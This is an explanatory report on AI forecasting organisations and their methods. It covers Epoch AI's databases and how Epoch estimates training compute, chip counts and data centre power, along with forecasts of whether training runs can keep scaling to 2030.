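# Organisations that forecast AI: their methods, money, influence and critics

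## What is AI forecasting, and who does it?

AI forecasting means estimating, usually in numbers, what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, when, and how economies and societies will change as a result. Some questions are narrow, such as how much computation companies will use to train the largest model of 2030. Others are broad, such as whether and when machines will match people across most intellectual work, and with what risk of catastrophe. A small set of organisations produces most of the figures that governments, donors, investors and journalists use when they discuss these questions. Nearly all of these organisations, apart from the banks and consultancies, began this work in 2014 or later.

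"AI forecasting" now also refers to forecasts made by AI systems, which start-ups sell on subjects from oil prices to elections. These are different from forecasts about AI, which may rely entirely on human judgment. The two are related mainly because they share people and methods.

### What forecasters publish

Organisations in this niche publish measured data, trend projections, collected human judgments, and models or scenarios.

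Measured data record what has already happened. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* describes databases of AI models, chips, data centres and investment. Epoch, a research nonprofit, publishes most of the data it collects. The main quantity is training compute, the total number of FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a computer, such as one multiplication) used to train a model. Companies often don't disclose this total, so many database entries are estimates. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes another widely quoted measurement, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need.

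A trend projection takes such a record and extends it. If the compute used in the largest training runs has quadrupled every year for ten years, a forecaster who expects the pattern to continue multiplies the latest figure by four for each further year, which gives 16 times as much compute in two years and 1,024 times as much in five. Many forecasters also adjust for better algorithms, which get more ability out of each FLOP. If a new method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, they count a training run that uses it as twice as large. They call the adjusted figure effective compute. The hard part is judging whether there will be enough money, electricity and chips for the trend to continue, and what abilities the extra compute will produce.

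Researchers collect people's forecasts about AI through surveys and tournaments. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace sent leading AI scientists a long list of questions about when AI would manage various tasks, from folding laundry to writing school essays, and 352 of them answered, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Tournaments take more of participants' time. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 ran for four months. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions, ranked among the most accurate in scored tournaments.

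Forecasters can also make conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking how a Democratic win at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Policymakers can use such forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* includes conditional forecasts of policies among the institute's main products.

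Models and scenarios go furthest beyond the data. A model is a set of equations that turns assumptions into a date or a quantity. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute it would take to train a system able to do the hardest work people do, and when a company or government could afford it. Investment banks and consultancies mostly start from task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up, and use it to estimate how much AI might add to economic output. A scenario tells a story about the future. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, narrates the arrival of superintelligent AI month by month, and comes with five research appendices and the code for its simulations.

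A single published date can depend on all of these. Cotra's model used a record of past compute, an extension of that record, and her own judgment about which comparison with the human brain to trust.

### Timelines, definitions and scores

An AI timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution over years, of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. People tend to quote only the middle figure, which makes 2060 look like a predicted date. Karnofsky's forecast also implied about a one-in-three chance that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

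The level of ability a forecast refers to matters as much as the year it gives. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each group defines it differently, and several prefer other terms. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project uses the automated coder, a milestone reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That could plausibly come years before AI transforms the world economy, so a forecaster who gives 2030 for an automated coder may agree with one who gives 2045 for transformative AI.

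In September 2022, eleven members of the forecasting team Samotsvety put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 81% and of AGI by the same date at 73%. The question about transformative AI excluded scenarios in which a catastrophe came first. The question about AGI included them, and it used a definition from the FTX Foundation, the charitable fund that had asked for the forecast. That definition was roughly AI that changes the world as profoundly as cheap machines fully able to replace human labour would. A reader who saw only the two figures would mistake the eight-point gap between different questions for a disagreement among the forecasters. Wording can have a much larger effect than this. Karnofsky notes that a minority of the AI researchers surveyed about timelines were asked slightly different questions and gave much later estimates.

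Forecasters state their beliefs as probabilities so that other people can check them, at least across many forecasts. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% occur. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

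The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling apart events that will and won't happen, as well as for calibration. Suppose seven of ten questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who gave all ten a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A forecaster who gave those seven 90% and the other three 10% scores 0.01, which is better.

Nobody can score a forecast about 2060 until 2060, so tournaments rank forecasters on questions that close within months or a few years.

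### How the niche formed

People have made predictions about AI since the field began in 1956, but for decades these came from individuals, often AI researchers speaking about their own work. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, was the first organisation to make forecasting AI a continuing project. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, which they refocused on AI. They thought public discussion of the subject was fragmented and had limited credibility, and they set out to gather the evidence on a website for researchers, donors and policymakers. AI Impacts now lists Grace as its one researcher, along with eighteen past contributors. These include Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, and Tegan McCaslin, who joined the first core team of the Forecasting Research Institute.

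Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, came to AI forecasting as a donor. Karnofsky announced in May 2016 that the foundation planned to make risks from advanced AI a major priority, and Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. The long staff reports behind such figures came later. According to a list Open Philanthropy published in 2024, Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain's computing power and Cotra's report both date from 2020, and Tom Davidson's reports on economic growth and on the base rate of technological breakthroughs date from 2021. Davidson's work on how quickly AI might go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them followed in 2023.

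Also in 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University opened a public tournament on technology and security. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020) describes how experts proposed a scenario three to seven years off, for example a new Cold War between the United States and China. They named signposts on the way to it, such as rising tension, and turned each one into a quantity that could be measured within 3 to 18 months, such as the volume of trade between the two countries by the end of the year. Members of the public forecast only these quantities.

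In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, Adam Russell (2022) announced the tournament's move to a University of Maryland laboratory, where American officials would set the questions and Open Philanthropy would pay. The research organisation RAND later took over the tournament and has since closed it. RAND's archive of it holds 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people.

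Foretell's most lasting result may have been the forecasting team Samotsvety. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland competed together on Foretell and invited other forecasters with strong records to join them.

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected figures on machine learning models from published papers. Their paper on training compute, with data on more than 100 models, drew enough attention in 2022 that seven of them founded an organisation that April. *What is Epoch?* (2025) lists Google, the British government's technology department and an electricity research institute among Epoch AI's clients. Later in 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues launched the Forecasting Research Institute, whose first large dataset came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

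In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. Lifland of Samotsvety did much of the forecasting, and Scott Alexander wrote the story. It reached a far larger audience than any staff report had.

The newest organisations in the field are companies that sell forecasts made by AI. A former Google DeepMind researcher co-founded Mantic in London, and the company launched publicly in August 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Former Meta employees founded Sooth Labs, and Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) describes its plan to forecast geopolitical and market events for businesses.

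On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and AIs also came second and fifth in the contest, which is held seasonally on the public forecasting platform Metaculus. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a reprint from *The Economist*. Hedge funds have been the quickest buyers, one founder told The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and the start-up Mantic has also worked for the British government.

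### Why it formed when it did

Why all this happened within about a decade is partly a matter of interpretation, but the founders' own accounts explain much of it. One reason is that forecasters now had a trend to plot. Karnofsky points out that AI research goes back to 1956, but models came within range of the size of insect brains and performed well on relatively difficult tasks only in the decade or so before he wrote. Once training compute had grown steadily for years, forecasters could ask when it would reach the scale of a human brain, and the volunteers who became Epoch could collect the data.

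Open Philanthropy, a large donor, also had to decide how much money should go to AI risk, which depended on when powerful AI might come. Karnofsky reports that he and his colleagues first talked to AI researchers and economists, and found that they could not state their own arguments precisely enough for anyone to refute them. No academic field studied the question, and he thought none was a natural fit, because the work was more like predicting an election than doing political science, and more like trading in financial markets than doing economics. He also declined to rely on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. So the foundation's staff wrote the reports themselves and paid outside experts to review them.

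AI forecasting also drew on a community of practised forecasters. Tetlock had run small tournaments since 1984, and the early ones drew more than 250 people who commented on politics and economics for a living, according to Built In's *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions*. His later Good Judgment Project selected the best performers, trained them in probabilistic thinking, put them in teams and combined their answers with an algorithm. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* credits these methods for the project's accuracy. Metaculus similarly requires its paid "Pro" forecasters to have scores in the top 2% of all users, according to FAS's *(Mathematically) Predicting the Future with Professional Forecaster Philipp Schoenegger*.

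By 2022 tournament forecasters had a method that worked on short-term questions and wanted to try it on harder ones. In its launch announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute listed improbable events, distant outcomes and topics too complex for a single forecast as the gaps to fill. Forecasting AI involves all three. Samotsvety's members, who came from the tournament community, spent several weekly meetings going through one of the donor's reports, Carlsmith's on power-seeking AI, section by section before giving their forecasts.

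### The main producers

| Producer | What it publishes | Method in a phrase | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Databases on models, chips and data centres; tests of AI ability; projections | Counts, estimates and extended trends | Government departments, AI and energy companies, journalists, other forecasters |
| AI Impacts | Surveys of AI researchers; histories of earlier technologies | Questionnaires and historical comparison | Researchers, donors and policymakers |
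| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Long staff reports, mostly from 2020 to 2023 | Models of compute, the brain and economic growth | Its own grantmakers; other forecasters |
| AI Futures Project | *AI 2027* and models of AI timelines | Simulation joined to a story | General readers, journalists, people in AI policy |
| Samotsvety and similar teams | Probabilities on set questions | Combined judgments of people with strong records | Donors, such as the FTX Foundation in 2022 |
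| Forecasting Research Institute | Tournaments, expert panels, conditional forecasts | Experts and superforecasters answer the same questions | Government agencies, AI companies, donors |
| Metaculus | Running forecasts on public questions, including AGI dates | Combined predictions of a large crowd | Journalists, researchers, other forecasters |
| Investment banks and consultancies | Effects of AI on output, jobs and investment | Task exposure turned into economic growth | Investors, executives, governments |
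| FutureSearch, Mantic, Preseen | Forecasts to order, mostly on markets and politics | Language models that gather evidence and assign probabilities | Hedge funds, large companies, the British government |

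## How does Epoch AI estimate the compute, chips and data behind AI models?

Epoch AI's staff use arithmetic to estimate what AI companies don't disclose, such as the chips used for a model whose size is public, or the contents of an announced data centre. Other forecasters use the results. Epoch AI's review of 2025 quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who took the recent rate of software progress for his next timelines model from one of Epoch's indices (Epoch AI, 2026).

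### The databases

Epoch AI's oldest database covers AI models and listed 3,731 of them in late November 2026. For a model to be included, reliable documents must show that it exists, it must learn from data, and somebody must have trained it. For example, Epoch AI says the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies although it has no paper of its own, while a theoretical work on similar systems does not qualify.

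Epoch marks 1,128 of the models as notable. A model qualifies if more than 5,000 papers cite it, if more than a million people use it each month, or if it was the best in existence at a task of genuine interest. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add models for historical importance or at their own discretion. An older version of the rules, Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, set the citation threshold at 1,000.

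Many of Epoch's trend lines use only frontier models, meaning those with the most training compute when they were released. Epoch's guide to its data fields counts the top five, which gives 138 models, but its *Data on AI Models* (2025) counts the top ten.

Many entries are incomplete. Epoch has a parameter count (how many adjustable numbers the model learns) for 64% of the models, training compute for 38% and training cost for 6%.

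| Database | Contents |
|---|---|
| AI models | 3,731 models, with size, training data, compute and cost where Epoch has them |
| AI hardware | Speed and power use of the chips |
| AI chip sales | Estimated sales of AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon |
| Chip owners and chip users | Which companies hold the chips, and how much compute the leading developers use |
| GPU clusters | More than 500 large groups of linked chips |
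| AI data centres | 99 sites in late November 2026 |
| AI companies | Revenue and other business figures for leading developers |
| Benchmarking hub | Test scores from Epoch, developers and third parties, combined in the Epoch Capabilities Index |

Each model's record has a confidence label, which has stood for a 90% interval since Epoch AI redefined it in June 2024. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 30. For a confident entry of 10²⁵ FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the interval runs from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵. For a speculative entry, it covers almost a thousandfold range.

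Epoch AI publishes notes for 45% of the models. The notes often show how it calculated an estimate, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. It also asks readers to report mistakes by email.

### Counting the operations

When a company has published a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, Epoch counts the operations directly. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two FLOP per parameter. This calculation is the forward pass, which produces the model's prediction. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic. One token therefore takes about 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter:

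training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. If a company trains a model on the same text twice, Epoch counts the tokens twice.

Epoch AI adjusts the formula for "mixture of experts" models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, by counting only those parameters. The formula also overestimates compute when some parameters aren't used in multiplications. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch's layer-by-layer count is about 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying the formula to all 210 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens gives about 9.5 × 10¹⁸, or 35% more. The formula's result is higher because about 30% of the parameters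 are in tables that convert words into numbers, which the computer looks up without multiplying. These tables make up a much smaller share of today's far larger models, so the formula is more accurate for those models.

### Working back from the chips

When a company has described its hardware instead, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak speed the run achieved. Large runs typically reach only 30% to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another.

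Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and utilisation is 35%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the estimate is:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Because the four numbers are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the total in the same proportion. If utilisation was 50%, the total rises by 43% to 3.9 × 10²⁵. If the run lasted 60 days instead of 90, the total falls by a third to 1.8 × 10²⁵. Errors can also compound. A 60-day run at 30% utilisation comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵, while a 120-day run at 50% comes to 5.2 × 10²⁵, more than three times as much, and both sets of assumptions could look reasonable to an outsider.

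Epoch usually has to assume the utilisation, since it has a figure based on useful training work for only 63 of the 3,731 models. In *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they were uncertain which rate was best. The estimate also depends on the number format, because chips run faster on less precise numbers. MedBERT's developers trained the medical language model for a week on a single chip, but didn't report the format or which of the chip's circuits they used. Epoch estimates that this missing information alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

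For this reason Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can. For a few models it can use both methods. Meta reported that Llama 2 70B, an openly released model with 70 billion parameters, took 1,720,320 chip-hours. At 312 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 40%, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting operations over 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10²³, which is 9% more. The estimates would match if utilisation had been about 43%. The small gap suggests the arithmetic is sound, but Llama 2 is one of the best-documented recent models, and the leading companies now publish much less.

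### When a company discloses nothing

When a company publishes no details about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute from its scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. Epoch collects other models whose compute and benchmark scores are both available, and for each benchmark it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question. Staff combine many benchmarks to reduce the error, and check the curves against results they left out of the fitting. They also use evidence about how many chips the company owned, when they have it.

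The method can overestimate compute when a company has better training data or algorithms, because its model scores higher for the same number of FLOP. Epoch reduces this problem by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency. For leading models from 2024, it used only models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also tells researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, since the reasoning would be circular.

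Epoch AI used this approach to search for models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which European law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and found 33. Image and video generators have no standard benchmarks, so staff looked at users' preferences and each developer's computing resources. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 without technical details, Epoch relied on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run, and it labels the result speculative.

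### Counting the world's chips

Epoch also estimates how much AI hardware exists, whoever uses it. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares peak speeds in a number format common in AI. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

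Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip types, using executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated average price. Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that outside China the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of its newer Blackwell generation. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low.

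The Hopper check is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's estimate agrees with Nvidia's own figure partly as a result of Epoch adjusting it to agree. In January 2026 Epoch found a bug that had made its model use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Correcting it would have raised the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, so staff increased their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

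Corrections for other chipmakers have been larger. In March 2026 Epoch cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after it started using Amazon's sales disclosures. The old estimate was about 1.8 times the new one, whereas most of Epoch's uncertainty intervals extend by a factor of only about 1.5 in either direction. In January it had raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's chips by 36%, mainly because it decided that Google had moved to newer types sooner than it had thought. Its estimate of the number of Google chips rose by only 5%.

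Other Epoch AI datasets track where the chips go. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute in its records at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent much of their capacity to AI developers, so the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it.

### Watching data centres from above

To track data centres, Epoch AI's staff start with company announcements, news reports and their own earlier research, then look for each site in satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of newly cleared land, and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Epoch AI says three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators, and an electrical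 substation.

The cooling equipment matters most for the estimate. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the cooling capacity shows roughly how much power they can use. Epoch's model estimates that capacity from the type of equipment and details such as the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model estimated their capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site states the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.

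Staff then reduce the cooling figure to IT power, the power used by the computing equipment alone, and estimate how many chips it could run. An H100 draws 700 watts, but Epoch assumes that servers, networking and other equipment bring the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. A site with 100 MW of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s. If staff don't know which chips are inside, they infer them from what the owner was buying at the time.

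A second source is the air-quality permits that American data centres normally need because their backup generators burn diesel. These permits list the number of generators and how much power each can supply. Companies often install enough backup to cover peak demand, though less often at the largest AI sites. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch had six estimates of the total power per building, between 139 and 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

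When Epoch checked the cooling model against sites where it had another estimate, the model's results were 77% to 118% of the reference value. Staff had tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so it may do worse on new sites. They expect 80% of their IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes bigger errors. When staff mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling fans visible from above, so the model doesn't work on them.

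The tracker changes quickly. On 27 November 2026 Epoch AI listed 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power, and the largest by power was Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Three days later it listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had gone from 946 to 1,246 MW and become the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* logs such changes automatically, including downward revisions. On 6 November, for example, Epoch AI cut its power estimate for Huawei's Horinger site in China from 184 to 170 MW.

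Even with these additions, Epoch estimated in early December that the tracker covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. It is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW, which together could have substantial capacity.

### The trends

| Quantity | Growth | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier models | About 5 times a year (90% interval: 4 to 6) | Since 2020 | Epoch AI |
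| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | Doubles every 9 months | Up to 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Purchase cost of leading AI supercomputers | Doubles every 13 months | Up to 2025 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Compute of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | Since August 2024 | Epoch AI, June 2026 |
| IT power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | Since mid-2024 | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
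| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | About 2.5 times a year | Since 2024 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |

The trend in training compute is fairly robust to errors in single entries. Growth of 5 times a year for six years multiplies compute by more than 15,000. If the estimate for the last model were three times too high, a line drawn between the first and last points would show growth of 5 times a year when the true rate was about 4.2. An error that affected all recent models in the same direction would distort the trend more, because including more of those models wouldn't average it out.

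The largest data centre's compute has grown faster than its power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The two doubling times imply that compute has grown about 3.3 times a year and power about 2.3 times, so compute per watt at record-holding sites has risen about 40% a year.

Epoch has also revised its view of how fast the world's total AI computing capacity is growing. It had estimated that this capacity was growing 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% interval: 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. In October 2026 it looked instead at the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter. These additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after ChatGPT's release, and have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and it thinks they may reflect a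 lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in volume.

Epoch AI bases the seven-month doubling on chip sales data, which cover most of the market. Its GPU clusters database covers only 10% to 20% of the world total, a figure that Tech Jacks Solutions' news brief *Epoch AI* wrongly applied to the doubling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used the clusters database to report that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. Because the database's coverage is low, those shares could be wrong if owners in one country are more secretive than in the other.

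Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. These sums cover serving customers as well as training, so they are not the cost of a single model.

### Gaps in the data

Epoch selects models partly for being expensive, popular or the best at something, and large training runs make all three more likely. Its notable models are therefore probably larger than typical ones, and the frontier trend covers only the biggest spenders. Estimation errors can exaggerate this selection effect, since a model is more likely to make the top five or ten if Epoch has overestimated its compute. Coverage also varies by field and period. In June 2026 the database held 1,801 language models from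 2018 onwards but only 215 models of any kind from before 2010. Epoch decided to concentrate on frontier models in 2026 and to follow the others less closely.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because Epoch can't fix it with more staff. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* describes its researchers' appeal in the *Communications of the ACM*, a computing journal, for developers to report the compute they use. Many still don't even report which chips they trained on. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, examined the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models in May 2026. It found that Zhipu AI was the only notable Chinese or American developer to have documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. News reports say that DeepSeek also uses them, but DeepSeek's own documents don't mention it.

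Reinforcement learning has made the counting formula less reliable. In this kind of training, which usually follows the main run on text, the model attempts many problems and the developer's software rewards the successful answers. Applying the standard formula to the original text misses this work. Generating answers takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and training on them takes another 6. For a model the size of GPT-3, generating 200 billion tokens of answers and training on all of them would add 8 × 175 billion × 200 billion, or 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly doubling the original total. Epoch's definition of training compute includes such later stages, and a copy of its data on the website DataHub has a separate field for them. However, companies rarely disclose how many tokens their models generate in training.

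In 2025 Epoch's researchers judged that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. They thought OpenAI could improve its models more cheaply at that point by expanding reinforcement learning than by making the main training run larger. If they are right, a company's newest flagship model doesn't always use the most training compute, and estimates from benchmark scores can rank two models in the wrong order. GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4.5 on most tests, so a curve fitted to older models would have assigned it more compute.

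A count for one model also leaves out much of the compute a company uses to develop it. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the FLOP that went into the final version, so it excludes experiments and abandoned runs. Epoch has since begun a database that estimates the total compute each leading developer uses for research, training and serving customers. The database, described in *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), includes the experiments, but Epoch can't assign them to particular models.

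## How does Epoch AI get from its data to claims about the future?

Epoch AI's staff start most forecasts by extending a recorded trend, and they keep that forecast unless they find a decisive reason the growth would stop. In 2024 they used this method to forecast the size of training runs, and in 2025 to forecast what AI systems will be able to do.

### Can training runs keep growing until 2030?

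In August 2024 the largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring it to 5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That would be as large a proportional increase over GPT-4 as GPT-4 was over GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) estimates the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, to see whether any physical limit would prevent this growth.

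| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | A company spreads one run across data centres in several American regions |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Output of AI chips grows 30% to 100% a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Developers train on images and video as well as text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Developers process more text in parallel as models grow |

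To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, Epoch started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips drawing about 27 MW. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

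To estimate supply, staff projected that American data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 GW by 2030. Other computing, such as web services, would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. The best-resourced company might hold a third of that and put 80% of its share, about 8 GW, into one run. The margin over 6 GW is thin and depends heavily on the growth rate, because AI gets only what other uses leave over. Epoch assumed that total capacity would grow 15% a year. At 10%, the low end of what it thought achievable, AI would have about 12 GW and the single run about 3 GW.

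The main bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and the supply of that memory. In Epoch's median projection, a single training run could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run that stayed on trend would need almost 20 million.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. Developers usually enlarge the model and its training text together, so 30 times the text supports about 900 times the compute, or 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Larger training runs would need images, video or AI-generated text. Epoch's range for data is wide partly because nobody knows how many text tokens an image is worth in training. Its staff used values from 2 to 290 and called this "an extremely rough guess".

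The latency limit exists because a computer must finish one batch of training text before it starts the next. Larger models take longer to process each batch, and making batches bigger helps little beyond a certain size. A training run that has to finish within months can therefore process only a limited number of batches.

Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible. Power would be the first limit and chips the second, although power might be easier to expand, since gas and solar plants can be built in under two years. At the low end of Epoch's power estimate, though, the largest possible run would be only 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The study also didn't forecast whether companies would pay for a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

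### What has happened to the four limits since

Colossus 2 has 1.2 GW of IT power, which is already within the 1 to 5 GW that Epoch had thought possible for a single campus by 2030. If the power of the largest site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass 5 GW in the summer of 2028.

However, estimates of the power needed have also risen. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports Epoch's 2025 projection that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 GW. In a paper with the electricity institute EPRI, Epoch AI put the largest training runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI found that training, experiments and serving customers each take roughly a third of AI power. If a company put a third of its capacity into its largest run, instead of the 80% assumed in the 2024 study, the run would get about 3 GW instead of 8. Companies could temporarily shift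 capacity to a big run, but they would have to take it from paying customers or research.

Chip supply has grown about as Epoch expected. The 2024 study assumed that output would grow 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so the compute sold would grow 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. Measured growth since 2024 has been about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* records that the compute in Google-designed chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

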